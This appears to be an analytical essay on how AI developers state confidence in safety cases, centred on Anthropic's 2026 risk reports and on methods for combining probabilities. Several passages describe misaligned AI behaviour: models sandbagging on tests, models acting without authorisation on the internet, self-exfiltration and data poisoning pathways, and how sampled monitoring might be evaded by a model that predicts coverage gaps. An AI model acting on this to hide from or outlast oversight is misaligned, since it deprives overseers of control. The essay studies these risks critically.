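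On 10 April, Anthropic corrected the document but kept the same rating. The original text had given the impression that an exercise in which people tried to defeat the monitoring covered the full system, but it had covered only one component.

"Very low, but higher" gives more information than repeating "very low" would have. It also shows that the category "very low" covered two levels of risk that Anthropic itself considered different. Readers can tell which model Anthropic rated riskier, but not whether the risk rose by a tenth or became ten times as large.

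### From "very low" to "low" in August 2026

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) concentrated on two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model called Model 2. A model is misaligned, roughly, if something in its processing would be objectionable to a reasonable person who fully understood it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company raised its rating for this risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

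Anthropic had reported three of these incidents on 30 July. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that another organisation had misconfigured a testing environment it ran, which let Claude models reach the internet and gain unauthorised access to real computer systems. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

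Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but that it had changed the rating because of increased uncertainty. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) described the change as a response to uncertainty rather than to new evidence. The two are hard to separate, because the incidents were evidence about how models behave and how well people contain them.

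The word "low" could therefore mean either that Anthropic now expected more harm or that it expected about as much harm as before but was less sure of the estimate. The difference matters because better safeguards can reduce expected harm, while uncertainty about the estimate is a reason to gather more evidence.

A verbal rating can also conceal disagreement among the people who chose it. Anthropic rated the risk "low", but it also had an instance of Mythos 5 review the draft report with access to internal messages and documents. The review described the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. A review by one of the models under assessment is weak evidence of the draft's quality, as the model acknowledged, but Anthropic published it and called its criticisms fair.

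Missing evidence affected more than the misalignment rating. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, as its tests based on fixed tasks stopped being informative.

### How the formal risk model works

The August report also contained something the earlier ones lacked, a formal model of how the parts of the misalignment risk fit together. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), an explanation posted on the forum LessWrong, goes through it step by step. The model defines risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent, and begins by splitting it into three:

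total risk = covered risk + risk through other pathways + risk from deliberate engineering

The covered risk comes from misalignment that arises naturally in training and does harm through one of eight listed pathways. In one, a model copies itself to outside computers, and in another it poisons the training data of future models. Deliberate engineering means a person or another AI system caused the misalignment on purpose.

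Anthropic then divides the covered risk by type of misalignment. Known misalignment is any kind that the company has reason to think exists, usually because it has seen examples. Unknown misalignment may be pervasive, meaning that it would appear across a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, meaning that it would appear only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. For each type:

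risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm left unprevented

So far this is bookkeeping, and it is true by definition. The substance lies in the values, and Anthropic supplied words:

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it occurs | Share left unprevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
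| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, rated together with harm | Low, rated together with probability | Low |

Laying the argument out like this makes it easier to criticise. For instance, the argument about unknown pervasive misalignment depends almost entirely on the probability being very low, because Anthropic gave no rating for the harm and was only modestly confident of preventing it. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubted even the modest claim, arguing that a company is unlikely to have guarded against a problem it has failed to detect.

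Verbal ratings can't be multiplied until a reader assigns numbers to them, and readers may choose different numbers. If one reader takes "very low" to mean 0.001 and "somewhat low" to mean 0.2, the product is 0.0002. If another takes them to mean 0.05 and 0.4, the product is 0.02. Their results from the same row of the same table differ by a factor of 100, before either has decided how bad the harm would be.

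Verbal ratings are also harder to add than numbers. Anthropic rated the risk from deliberate engineering, one of three parts of the total, as "low". No part can be negative, so the total must be at least as large as each part. As thezvi pointed out, the overall risk therefore could not have been better than "low", whatever the incidents had shown. Anthropic's statement that its arguments still supported "very low" is consistent with this if it referred only to the covered risk, or if "low" meant a smaller risk for one part than for the whole.

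### One claim beneath the others

Much of the argument depends on what Anthropic called Claim 1, which is not a factor in the formula. Claim 1 is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine its oversight without leaving signs. If the claim is right, the absence of warning signs is good evidence that nothing is badly wrong. Otherwise, a dangerous model would look much like a safe one, and the absence of signs would have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

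The evidence for Claim 1 came mostly from tests in which models were poor at reasoning without writing their thoughts down, leaving things out of their written reasoning and disguising their actions. A model with strong covert capabilities might also sandbag on those tests. Anthropic listed this problem first among the section's limitations, followed by the possibility that abilities could change suddenly as models grow and the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believed. It also acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 did.

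This matters for the overall rating because "unlikely" leaves some probability that Claim 1 is false. If that probability is 0.10, there is a one-in-ten chance that several of the reassuring ratings in the table lose much of their support together. Rating each claim verbally does not show this dependence. The limitations section does, but Anthropic did not explain how much it allowed for those limitations when it chose "low".

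Anthropic's argument for its monitoring shows what a more quantitative treatment might look like. The company reasoned that a model trying to cause harm would usually need several attempts, that many of these would be monitored, and that the monitors would catch at least one. According to thezvi, one monitor covered every reasoned output from the most common agent software, but only 5% of other reasoned outputs that showed signs of tool use.

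If each attempt has a 5% chance of being in the sample, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts falls in it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. A second stage filters out false alarms, but in two of Anthropic's own trials it also discarded most of the real problems. If it discarded half of them, the chance of detection for fifty attempts would fall to 72%. Other monitors would raise that chance. It would be lower if the model could guess which traffic went unread, and Anthropic conceded that a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps in coverage.

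That concession is a fair reason not to publish 72% as if it were a measurement, but the calculation would still have shown readers that detection depended heavily on how many times a model tried. A recent failure also counts against the general claim that Anthropic would notice. According to thezvi, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during the misconfigured cybersecurity tests, and the company discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records.

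*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that when Anthropic published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the UK institute's incident. These transcripts bore directly on Anthropic's claim that known misalignment was doing little harm. The gap arose because the institute had announced the incident only ten days earlier. Anthropic disclosed it as a caveat to the claim and kept its rating of "low".

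### Eleven months without classifiers

When Anthropic published its February ratings, it did not know about the most instructive gap of the series. The company had introduced classifiers with its models in May 2025. These are separate programs that check exchanges with a model and block those that might help someone build a biological weapon. Until April 2026, they did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate their answers for training.

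According to The Next Web's account of the August report, around 50,000 people had this access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, often with screening too weak to stop even the less capable kind of attacker that Anthropic plans for. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody could find suspicious exchanges later without going back to the raw transcripts.

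Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message that people had sent in those months, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people were paid to attack the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. The company concluded that the failure was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

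This is reassuring about those 133 million exchanges, provided that Sonnet 5 rarely overlooks a dangerous one, but less reassuring about everything else. Anthropic wrote that the discovery had increased its estimate of the chance of "other, similar issues unknown to us". It also retroactively raised its February risk rating from "very low" to low, because the earlier report had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk.

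Nobody at Anthropic had noticed the classifier failure in February, so no method of stating confidence could have put it into that month's report. But a method can specify how far confidence should fall after such a discovery. Suppose a reviewer believed in February that there was a 0.20 chance that Anthropic's checks were poor, and that a failure this large would come to light in half of all companies with poor checks and in one in twenty of those with good ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.50 / 0.05, or 10, so the odds of poor checks rise from 0.25 to 2.5, a probability of 0.71. These inputs are invented, and another reviewer would choose different ones, but the two could then argue about the inputs. Anthropic's readers know that its confidence fell, but not what it was before or after.

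The correction still counts in Anthropic's favour, because a company that wanted only to look safe could have left the old rating alone. It is also the clearest example in the series of a specific gap changing a rating, but it came six months too late for anyone to use in making a decision.

### After the August report

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight because they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, whereas in 2025 METR could interview staff and request further evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the new review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers wrote that they had not changed any conclusion in response to Anthropic's comments.

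thezvi writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. An outside reviewer who doubts the argument for a rating can more easily accept an adjective like "low" than a figure, because the adjective fits many different estimates.

Six days later, Anthropic described the same kind of risk in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before a planned public sale of shares. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, the company told prospective investors that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle or diffuse misbehaviour. To find out how likely this was, investors would have to consult the August report, which rated the risk "low".

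### What readers take the words to mean

Climate scientists have tried to fix this problem by defining their vocabulary. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments, assigns a probability range to each of its standard phrases. "Very likely" means a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" one below 10%.

Psychologists then tested whether the definitions worked. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por gave volunteers sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probability each sentence was meant to convey. Some volunteers saw the words alone, some also had the panel's table of definitions, and others saw the numerical range printed beside the phrase. People's estimates were generally closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when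 they had the table, but printing the range in the sentence reduced this gap.

Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the comparison in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014). Across the samples, readers again came closer to the official meanings when the phrases had numbers beside them, and they also distinguished better between phrases.

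These readers were members of the public reading about the climate, and a company's board or a regulator may interpret a risk report more accurately. The direction of the error is also not especially alarming, since a reader who pulls "very low" towards 50% will overestimate the danger. Writers of safety cases should worry more that readers misunderstood the phrases even with the definitions in front of them, and Anthropic's readers have no definitions. thezvi, who read the August report closely and disputed it claim by claim, found no strict boundary between "very low", "low" and "medium", and would himself have leaned towards "medium".

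Borrowing the climate panel's scale would not be enough, because catastrophic risks need much finer distinctions between very low probabilities. The scale's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety objective for AI systems that set the limit at one in ten million per year. A yearly risk of one in 200 would be 50,000 times that limit and still count as "exceptionally unlikely".

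### The case for words

Anthropic had a good reason for avoiding a number in 2025. If the people who know a system best can't agree on a probability, an average of their guesses printed to two decimal places will look like a measurement. Readers may then quote it without the caveats, compare it with figures that other companies produced in other ways, and use it in further calculations. They are less likely to do this with the word "low", which is plainly a judgement.

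Verbal ratings also keep attention on the reasoning. In 2025, METR's reviewers did not need a probability to ask whether an objection would change the conclusion, and their answers were more informative than a dispute over whether the risk was 0.5% or 0.8% would have been. Barrett and colleagues' verbal verdicts on Google DeepMind's safety case had the same advantage.

This supports avoiding more precision than the evidence allows, but not leaving the scale undefined. A developer could publish the range of probabilities it associates with "very low", and report that its senior staff disagreed and by how much, without claiming to have measured anything. It could also rate the level of every risk separately from the uncertainty about it, as Anthropic did for novel weapons in February. Vague words benefit the developer in a way unrelated to honesty, because later events can hardly ever prove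 them wrong.

In the four-area example, the developer might rate the risk of material help to attackers as "very low but not negligible" and list the untested area D among the limitations. Both statements could be sincere, but the developer could have given the same rating if it had tested D and the model had passed. The decision-maker, who needs confidence of at least 0.90 in S, would have to convert the phrase into a number and then decide how much to subtract for the missing test of D, despite knowing less about the model than the developer does.

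## Giving one probability for the whole case

The developer in the four-area example could give the decision-maker a probability that S is true, rather than a phrase. It already has confidence 0.99 in each tested area, but also needs a figure for D. Suppose its experts consider the model's related abilities and the record of earlier models, and settle on 0.95. No test supports this judgement, and other experts might have chosen a different figure. The developer then needs a rule for combining the four figures.

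### Multiplying confidence or adding doubts

The product rule multiplies the confidence in each part:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.922

This is correct if the areas are independent, or if each figure after the first is the confidence in that area assuming the model is safe in the earlier ones.

The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubts instead, where doubt is one minus confidence:

0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.08

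Confidence in S is then at least 1 − 0.08, or 0.92. S is false only if the model is dangerous in at least one area, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the four separate probabilities. It may be lower than the sum, because the sum counts twice any case in which the model is dangerous in two areas.

The sum-of-doubts rule needs no assumption about dependence, because the reasoning above holds however the areas are related. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) lists it this way, but *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes it as assuming independence.

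Confidence in S also can't exceed 0.95, because S requires the model to be safe in D. If the developer's four judgements are sound, confidence in S is between 0.92 and 0.95 under any pattern of dependence, which is above the 0.90 bar. The judgement about D matters far more here than the choice of rule.

### Seven components at 99.3% each

Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to a small part of the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. That part claims that the developer will detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. (The 2026 review of Google DeepMind's scheming case is a separate paper, whose first author is also named Barrett.)

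Three subclaims support this. They are that monitoring detects the attack within one day, that the developer revises its safety case within five more days, and that it takes the model offline within one day of finding that the top claim no longer holds. Each subclaim depends on evidence and on a side-claim that the evidence is relevant. A further side-claim connects the three subclaims to the conclusion, which makes seven components in all.

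As an illustration, they assumed that the evidence gave the three subclaims probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, and also assigned figures to the side-claims. The product rule then gave the conclusion a confidence of about 0.2. The doubts added up to more than 1, so the other rule gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero.

They then worked backwards from an overall confidence of 0.95. If all seven components have the same confidence p, the two rules require:

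- product: p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.9927
- sum of doubts: 1 − 7 × (1 − p) = 0.95, so p = 0.9929

Either way, the developer needs about 99.3% confidence in every component. Barrett and colleagues think this would be very hard, especially for claims about the future. One of the seven components, for example, concerns whether executives would shut down a commercial product within a day. A full safety case also has many more components. By the same arithmetic, fifty components would each need 99.9% confidence.

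Under both rules, every additional uncertain claim lowers the total, so a thorough case scores worse than a careless one. In the four-area example, a developer that forgot about D would report 0.970, while one that admits the gap would report 0.922. Barrett and colleagues note that Assurance 2.0, the method they followed, lets analysts raise the result by hand to compensate. Such an adjustment could restore confidence that a careful argument deserves, but it could also let the developer report whatever number it wanted.

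### Language models as a panel of experts

The rules don't cover how to get the figures for the components. For claims that need a forecast, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. They replaced the experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave each instance one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The panel ran for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average weighted towards instances whose answers had changed little between rounds.

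They tried this on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that were posted after the model's training data ended and have since resolved. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the site's human forecasters and was better calibrated, meaning that events it called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. This is encouraging, particularly because the humans sometimes had over six months' more information. But calibration is only part of accuracy. If 40 of the 100 events had happened, a forecaster who answered 40% to every question would be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would be useless for telling which events were more likely.

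They then asked the panel about eight defeaters in the cyber template. The panel gave a 19% probability that models would scheme and evade fine-tuning, and probabilities between 62% and 73% for the other seven. Across ten runs of the whole procedure, the standard deviations were only 4 to 7 percentage points, which the researchers took as a sign of consistency.

Fifty copies of one model share training data and blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among fifty people with different experience. The seven high figures also differ so little, compared with the variation between runs, that the panel may hardly have distinguished one doubt from another. A newer model might well do better, and Barrett and colleagues suggest adding human experts. Even with both changes, nobody could check the panel's accuracy on a question like D until the answer is known.

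### When subclaims overlap or depend on one another

Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, no longer recommend either rule for general use. Both rules treat every subclaim as one more thing that could go wrong, even when it is an extra reason to believe the same conclusion. In their 2025 method, the analyst first asks how the subclaims together eliminate concerns (scenarios in which the main claim is false), then picks a formula to match.

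Suppose that testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and that an automated inspection of the code gives 90%. A problem has to escape both methods to go unnoticed, so if they fail independently, the analyst multiplies the doubts (5% × 10% = 0.5%), which leaves 99.5% confidence. But if the inspection can only find problems that testing would find anyway, confidence stays at 95%.

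The seven-day claim is different because the developer can't respond to an attack that it hasn't detected. Each of the claim's subclaims assumes that the previous one holds, so Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that multiplying their probabilities is exactly right.

They apply their formulas to three subclaims with confidence 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80:

| How the subclaims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
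|---|---|---|
| All must be true, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | At least 0.55 |
| All must be true, independent | Multiply the confidence | 0.612 |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply 0.90 by conditional figures of 0.89 and 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Each covers separate circumstances | Average, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.865 |
| They eliminate the same concerns | Take the highest | 0.90 |
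| Diverse evidence for the same claim | Multiply the doubts | 0.997 |

Doubt about the main claim ranges from 0.45 to 0.003, a factor of 150, so choosing the wrong formula can cause a larger error than a poor estimate. Averaging is correct only when one set of circumstances applies at a time, as with a vehicle that is either on a motorway or in a town. It doesn't suit this case, because attackers can use the model in all four areas. The developer might still average them, since Bloomfield and Rushby give arguments divided by hazard as a typical use for averaging. With equal weights, S would then be 0.98, and it would still be 0.87 if the experts put D at only 0.50.

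The method also multiplies the result by confidence in the side-claim, which can produce odd answers. In the example about unreachable code, Bloomfield and Rushby suppose 90% confidence that the two kinds of evidence are diverse enough. Confidence in the main claim then falls from 99.5% to about 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. They read this as showing that diversity adds little when the side-claim is weak. But if the evidence were not diverse enough, the test results would still support 95% confidence, and averaging over the two possibilities gives 0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × 0.95, or about 0.99.

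For more complicated dependence, they recommend a Bayesian network, a diagram of which claims affect which others, with a table of conditional probabilities for each. In their software example, with invented figures, an incorrect program passed its tests 33% of the time, partly because the procedure for judging the results was unreliable. When they required a check that the specification was testable before testing began, the figure fell to 13%. The network showed the weakness of a test that had looked like ordinary supporting evidence in the original argument.

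### Twelve methods under test

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve published methods to see whether calculations of this kind deserve trust. Five methods used Bayesian networks, one used weighted averages, and six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related approaches, which measure the evidence for a claim separately from the evidence against it.

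They first looked for evidence that the methods worked. Most of the proposals offered only an example with a plausible answer. One also included an experiment with 31 master's students, and another included a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate.

Graydon and Holloway then looked for inputs that would make each of the twelve methods give implausible results. Where they could, they reproduced a method's published example and changed some of the inputs, keeping the original rules and weights so that nobody could easily accuse them of misusing the method. They got implausible results from nine methods. Two of the others had no worked example to reproduce, and the last one's example was unsuitable for this test.

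In six of the nine, good evidence for one claim hid missing or contrary evidence for another. One safety argument covered 21 hazards, and the method gave the evidence for its main claim a sufficiency score of 0.801 out of 1. When Graydon and Holloway cut the score for the evidence about a single hazard from 0.80 to 0.05, making that evidence nearly worthless, the main claim's score fell only to 0.765, which the method still treated as acceptable. They then merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score fell to 0.079.

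Another method let analysts enter how confident they were that the list of hazards was complete. With 85% confidence in the list, the method gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. When the researchers reduced confidence in the list to 0.1%, meaning near certainty that it had omissions, the method still gave 86.4% confidence in safety.

Both failures would be serious in a safety case with a known gap, because the missing evidence might barely affect the result. The product rule avoids this problem because S can never score higher than its weakest area, but S still depends on how analysts divide up the work. If the experts split D into two halves and gave each half 0.95 out of habit, S would fall to 0.876 and the decision-maker would block the release.

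Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these problems because reviewers check the logic of a case before anyone calculates a probability. A hazard with nearly worthless evidence would fail that check. Their formula also multiplies by confidence that the list is complete, so the final figure falls almost to zero if nobody trusts the list. They consider the examples about dividing hazards contrived. They argue that if an analyst splits one test campaign into ten parts, each part deserves less confidence than the whole did, and the total should come out about right. That is true in principle, but it relies on experts adjusting their figures every time someone redraws the diagram.

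The reply is convincing about the examples, but it depends mostly on the earlier check. In that check, reviewers must decide whether each claim is true, and they don't know whether D is. If the reviewers decided wrongly, some of the later formulas would offer little protection, since Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that most methods, including theirs, are not particularly sensitive to one weak subclaim among many.

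Avoiding known errors also doesn't show that a method's answers are accurate. Graydon and Holloway wanted to see whether different analysts reach similar figures for the same argument, and whether different acceptable arguments for the same system lead to similar figures. They also proposed comparing confidence with accident records, but they recognised that accidents are rare and safety arguments are usually confidential. Bloomfield and Rushby report no such study for their method.

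Barrett and colleagues found reliable figures hard to produce, but thought that the effort of producing them improved the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby also argue for numbers, citing the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, in which officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently. But they give the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as a warning about relying on them, because managers there used risk estimates that were far too low while engineers had serious concerns they had not put into numbers. Graydon and Holloway think that an unproven number may be more dangerous than an equally unproven verbal judgement, because readers tend to trust it more.

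### Averaging over what the missing test might show

These disputes are mostly about how to combine figures. When an evaluation is known to be missing, the developer must also decide how to account for a result that nobody has. A Bayesian represents all uncertainty with probabilities and revises them as evidence arrives. Under this approach, the developer should consider every result the missing test might give, work out what it would believe after each one, and average those beliefs, weighting each by how likely that result is.

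Suppose that a test for D would always pass a safe model and would catch a dangerous one 90% of the time. The developer's confidence that the model is safe in D is 0.95, and the calculation goes as follows:

- The model passes if it is safe, or if it is dangerous and the test misses it. The probability of a pass is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.955.
- After a pass, confidence that the model is safe in D is 0.95 / 0.955 = 0.995. Confidence in S rises to 0.970 × 0.995 = 0.965.
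- A failure has probability 0.045. Since a safe model never fails, the model must be dangerous in D, and confidence in S falls to 0.
- The average is 0.955 × 0.965 + 0.045 × 0 = 0.922.

This is the figure the developer started with, because if it expected the test to raise its confidence on average, it would already have a reason to be more confident. The developer therefore can't justify a higher figure by imagining a favourable result. It also doesn't need to lower the figure for the missing test, since nobody has built one.

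A single probability is easy to act on. The decision-maker can compare 0.922 with the 0.90 bar, or use the 0.922 to calculate a risk. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the overall risk, which averages the risk if a claim is true and the risk if it is false, weighted by the probability of each. With the yearly risks used earlier, one in ten million if the claim is true and one in a thousand if it is false, the overall risk is about one in 13,000 per year.

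The probability also has to be consistent with the developer's other beliefs. The developer can't claim 0.95 confidence that the model is safe in D and then say the model is as likely to fail the new test as to pass it. If it did, someone could offer it a set of bets that it should consider fair but that would lose it money whatever happened.

Finally, other people can score the developer's probabilities. They may never learn from actual harm whether S was true, since attackers may never try to use a model that could help them. But the developer has also implied a 0.955 probability that the model would pass a good test for D. If someone later builds that test and runs it on the model, others can score the forecast with the Brier score, a standard measure that squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure). The developer would score 0.002 for a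 pass and 0.912 for a failure, where lower is better. One result would prove little, but scores from many such forecasts would show how much to trust the developer's judgement about untested areas.

The result depends on the experts' choice of 0.95 for D. The developer needs D to be at least 0.928 for S to reach 0.90. If the experts had chosen 0.92, S would be 0.893 and the decision-maker would block the release. Yet people probably can't distinguish 92% confidence from 95% for an ability that nobody has measured. One response is to give a range for D instead of a single figure.

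### The same number without a gap

A second developer has tests for all four areas. They are slightly less convincing than the first developer's tests, and its confidence in each area is 0.98. By the product rule, its confidence in S is 0.98⁴, which is also 0.922. If both developers report only this figure, the decision-maker can't tell that the second has tested everything and the first has guessed about the hardest part.

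A single probability for the whole case leaves out what the economist John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), called the weight of an argument, meaning roughly how much relevant evidence someone has. New evidence may raise or lower the probability of the conclusion, but it always adds weight. Burton and Herd distinguish probability from weight in this way.

Someone might reasonably give a 0.50 probability of landing heads next to both a coin that has landed heads 5,000 times in 10,000 tosses and an untossed coin of unknown bias. If each coin then landed heads ten times in a row, the probability for the first coin would hardly move, while the probability for the second would rise to 0.92 for someone who had considered every possible bias equally likely. Philosophers call the first coin's probability more resilient, because new evidence changes it less.

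Safety engineers sometimes use "weight of evidence" to mean how well a result distinguishes a claim from its opposite, as *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) does. One common measure of this is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Two equally strong results in opposite directions cancel out on that measure, but both add weight in Keynes's sense because the developer knows more than before.

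The engineers' measures can still help to expose a gap. Barrett and colleagues warn that confidence may be high after a test only because it was high before. One remedy they describe is to subtract the earlier figure from the later one. If testing raised the developer's confidence in area A from 0.90 to 0.99, the difference is 0.09, while for D it is zero. Publishing the figures from before and after testing would show the decision-maker where the evidence came from.

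The developer could also report how resilient its number is to new evidence. One good test of D would change its confidence in S from 0.95 to either 0.965 or 0, while the second developer could repeat any of its tests and probably see little change. A Bayesian can fairly reply that the first developer's full set of probabilities already contains this information, and that the problem is publishing only one of them. But resilience depends on which new evidence one considers. As long as nobody can build a test for D, the 0.95 may stay the same for years simply because there is no new evidence that could change it.

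In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (2025), Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues object that a number doesn't show how it was reached, and that this information is lost once analysts combine numbers. They propose marking each claim as true, false or uncertain. Analysts may mark a claim true only if the evidence is consistent, unambiguous and from trusted sources and methods, or if someone can reliably control whether the claim holds. If a necessary claim is uncertain and none of the others is false, the conclusion is uncertain.

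Hafver and colleagues haven't yet tried this on a real safety case. In the four-area example, it would make S uncertain, so nobody could overlook the missing test. But S would be just as uncertain if the experts had put D at 0.50, so the decision-maker would learn nothing from the experts' judgement that the model is probably safe.

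## Probability ranges and how to calculate them

A probability range can include both what the experts think about area D, which the label "uncertain" leaves out, and how little they know about it, which the single figure of 0.95 doesn't show. The developer gives a lower and an upper probability for S, and the less it knows about D, the further apart they are.

### Lower and upper probabilities

An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing a red marble is 1/3. The probability of drawing a blue one is between 0, if the other 60 are all yellow, and 2/3, if they are all blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) discusses this example, which comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg.

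Each possible mix of marbles corresponds to a probability function, which assigns a probability to every event. The credal set is the set of all functions that the evidence does not rule out. The lower probability of an event is the smallest value that any function in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) describes these as a pessimistic and an optimistic assessment of the same event.

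The encyclopedia compares the credal set to a committee in which each probability function is one member's opinion. If all the members agree on a number, the range is just that number, so ordinary probability is a special case. If their opinions cover everything from 0 to 1, the range is called vacuous and represents complete ignorance.

The committee member who is most optimistic about a claim is also the most pessimistic about its opposite. This gives a simple rule:

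upper probability of a claim = 1 − lower probability of its opposite

If S has a range from 0.776 to 0.961, the claim that S is false has a range from 0.039 to 0.224. With a single probability, low confidence that a model is safe means high confidence that it is dangerous, but a range allows a developer to have low confidence in both claims. For example, both have a lower probability of 0 under the vacuous range.

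The four-area example first defined confidence as a willingness to bet. The statistician Peter Walley extended this definition to ranges, and his 1991 book, *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, helped popularise the field's name. He defined the lower probability as the highest price at which someone would buy a bet that pays £1 if the claim is true, and the upper probability as the lowest price at which she would sell that bet. An expert with a range from 0.80 to 0.99 for D would buy at 80p or less, sell at 99p or more, and decline to trade at any price in between. An expert with a single probability of 0.95 would buy at any price below 95p and sell at any price above it.

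A range leaves out some of the information in the credal set. In the urn, blue and yellow each have a range from 0 to 2/3, but every function in the set gives "blue or yellow" a probability of exactly 2/3, which can't be calculated from the two ranges alone.

The same thing can happen when a developer compares two models. Suppose a new version does better, with confidence 0.995 in each tested area, and nobody has tested either version in D. If D lies between 0.80 and 0.99 for both, S ranges from 0.776 to 0.961 for the old version and from 0.788 to 0.975 for the new one. These ranges overlap almost entirely. But if D has the same unknown value for both versions, the new one is more likely to be safe under every function in the set. If D could differ between versions, the developer can't rank them this way.

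*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) presents a programming language in which programmers name each unknown, and unknowns with the same name must take the same value. A safety case could similarly state which of its claims depend on the same missing evidence.

### Does a hidden number exist?

Two experts might give the same range for D for different reasons. One has a definite degree of belief but hasn't worked out what it is, perhaps because the interviewer stopped asking too soon. The other has thought carefully and concluded that the evidence doesn't support any particular number.

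The philosopher Isaac Levi called an expert's belief imprecise if she has a number but doesn't state it, and indeterminate if she has no number. He thought indeterminate beliefs were the interesting kind. In a passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he argued that someone can be clear about her own opinion and still refuse to give a number, because she has judged that any number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". Many readers attribute to the statistician I. J. Good the opposite view, that a precise probability sits inside a black box that its owner can't open. The supplement doubts that Good quite held this view.

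Most researchers now use "imprecise probability" for both kinds of belief, which hides the distinction. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would narrow the range. The belief is imprecise in Levi's sense if further questioning would narrow it, and indeterminate if only new evidence about the model would.

A known gap produces an indeterminate probability, because experts could spend another week examining their own opinions and would still have no test result for D. The range they give for an untested area probably reflects both the gap and opinions they haven't fully examined. An expert who begins with "0.70 to 0.99" might settle on "0.80 to 0.99" after an hour of careful questions, and only the uncertainty that remains is due to the gap. A developer should therefore question its experts until the range stops shrinking, and report the final range.

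The distinction also affects what a reader may do with a range. If a definite number exists somewhere between 0.80 and 0.99, the midpoint of 0.895 is a reasonable guess at it. If no number exists, 0.895 has no better claim than 0.81 or 0.98. (Many Bayesians reply that a rational person always has a definite number, which is one of the main objections to ranges.)

### The range for S

With nothing assumed about D, the developer calculates the range as follows:

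- Confidence that the model is safe in A, B and C together is still 0.970.
- The credal set contains a function for every possible value of D from 0 to 1.
- Because the areas are independent in the example, each function gives S a probability of 0.970 × D.
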